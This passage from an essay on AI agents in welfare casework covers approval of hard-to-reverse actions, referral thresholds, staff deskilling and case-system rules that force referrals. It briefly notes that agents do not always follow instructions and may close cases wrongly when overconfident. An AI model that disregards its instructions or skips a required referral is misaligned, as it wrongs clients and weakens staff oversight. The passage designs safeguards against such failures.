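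An office still has to decide what counts as hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that finds unnecessary software subscriptions, and suggests that a company would want to approve the cancellations. Closing a benefit deserves at least as much care, because a clerk can reopen the case with a few clicks but can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Anthropic's sample instruction also lists sending messages among the actions that need confirmation, but an agent that followed it for every routine letter would need hundreds of approvals a month.

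Anthropic's advice for agents that handle payments or customer records applies more directly to casework. Claude should not send a message as a named person unless that person has approved it or the message says an assistant wrote it. It should report a check as done only if it saw the result itself, and otherwise name whoever told it the check was done. These rules work well for a rent figure that somebody confirmed by phone.

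Under the same advice, Claude must use the figures in the documents on file for reports that others will rely on, even if a person says they are wrong. This guards against fraud and mistakes, but it could cause trouble in a job that depends on unrecorded knowledge, because a caseworker can't correct an outdated rent by telling the agent. The office needs a quick way to put what she knows on file, such as a signed and dated note.

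Agents also don't always follow instructions. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec 87% of the time, though that figure covers the whole document, not only its guidance on asking. For payments, Anthropic recommends the stronger safeguard of giving the agent a tool that can queue a payment but none that can send one. An office could likewise let the agent queue closures but not complete them.

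### Busy staff, slow answers and lost practice

Referrals can overwhelm the staff who remain. The agent in the earlier example asks 36 useful questions and 34 needless ones a month, which takes about 12 hours of staff time if each takes ten minutes to answer. Ten such caseloads take about 117 hours a month, which is most of a full-time job, so an office that counts all ten posts as savings will have nobody to answer the questions.

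The office could instead let the agents ask less when staff are busy. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable's customer-service agents have adjustable thresholds for this purpose. If a question costs 40 units in a busy week instead of 15, the break-even chance of error rises from 17.5% to 30%. The agents would guess on cases where the chance of error falls between those figures because the office was short of staff. Holding those cases would usually be fairer to the clients, provided their payments continue.

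Holding a case can also do harm, especially to new applicants, who have no existing benefit that continues during the hold. Every hold needs an end date. If the named person hasn't replied by then, the agent should pass the case to the deputy and never treat silence as permission to close it.

The people who can answer may also leave or lose practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial control rooms, where automation leaves people with the hardest work while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled. An office could keep its remaining caseworkers in practice by having them decide 5% of renewals themselves, or 20 a month from each caseload, without seeing the agent's suggestion. Somebody should also keep ringing the housing officer, so that he still knows a person at the office.

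### Referral rules fixed in advance

The hardest objection to answer is that an agent cannot ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. The asking rule uses the agent's own estimate of its chance of error, so an agent can follow the rule correctly and still fail to ask when that estimate is too low. If the manual seems to settle the fruit packer's case, the agent may put the chance at 2%, calculate an expected loss of 4 units from guessing, and close the case.

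The office can avoid this by deciding before the handover which types of case must go to a person, however confident the agent is. It can base the decision on error rates from replays and pilots. Suppose the agent would close all 40 of the earlier renewals without payslips, ten of them wrongly.

| Rule | Questions a month | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 10 × 200 = 2,000 |
| Ask about all 40 | 40 | 40 × 35 = 1,400 |
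| Ask only about the 12 with seasonal employers | 12 | 12 × 35 + 2 × 200 = 820 |

The narrow rule is the cheapest, although it still allows two wrongful closures. It works even if the agent suspects nothing about a particular employer, but it needs a sign that software can detect, such as the employer's industry, a previous note that reads "confirmed by phone", or a recent change of address. The case system should apply the rule, so that the agent can't decide to skip a referral.

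Some types of case will have no such sign, or nobody will have thought of them. The office can send a random sample of the remaining cases to a person, but this finds rare problems slowly. If an unknown type comes up four times a month and the office samples 2% of cases, a reviewer will see about one a year. The office is more likely to learn of the problem first from a client who appeals, so the closure letter should state plainly that an AI agent prepared the decision and give the phone number of a person who can reopen the case.
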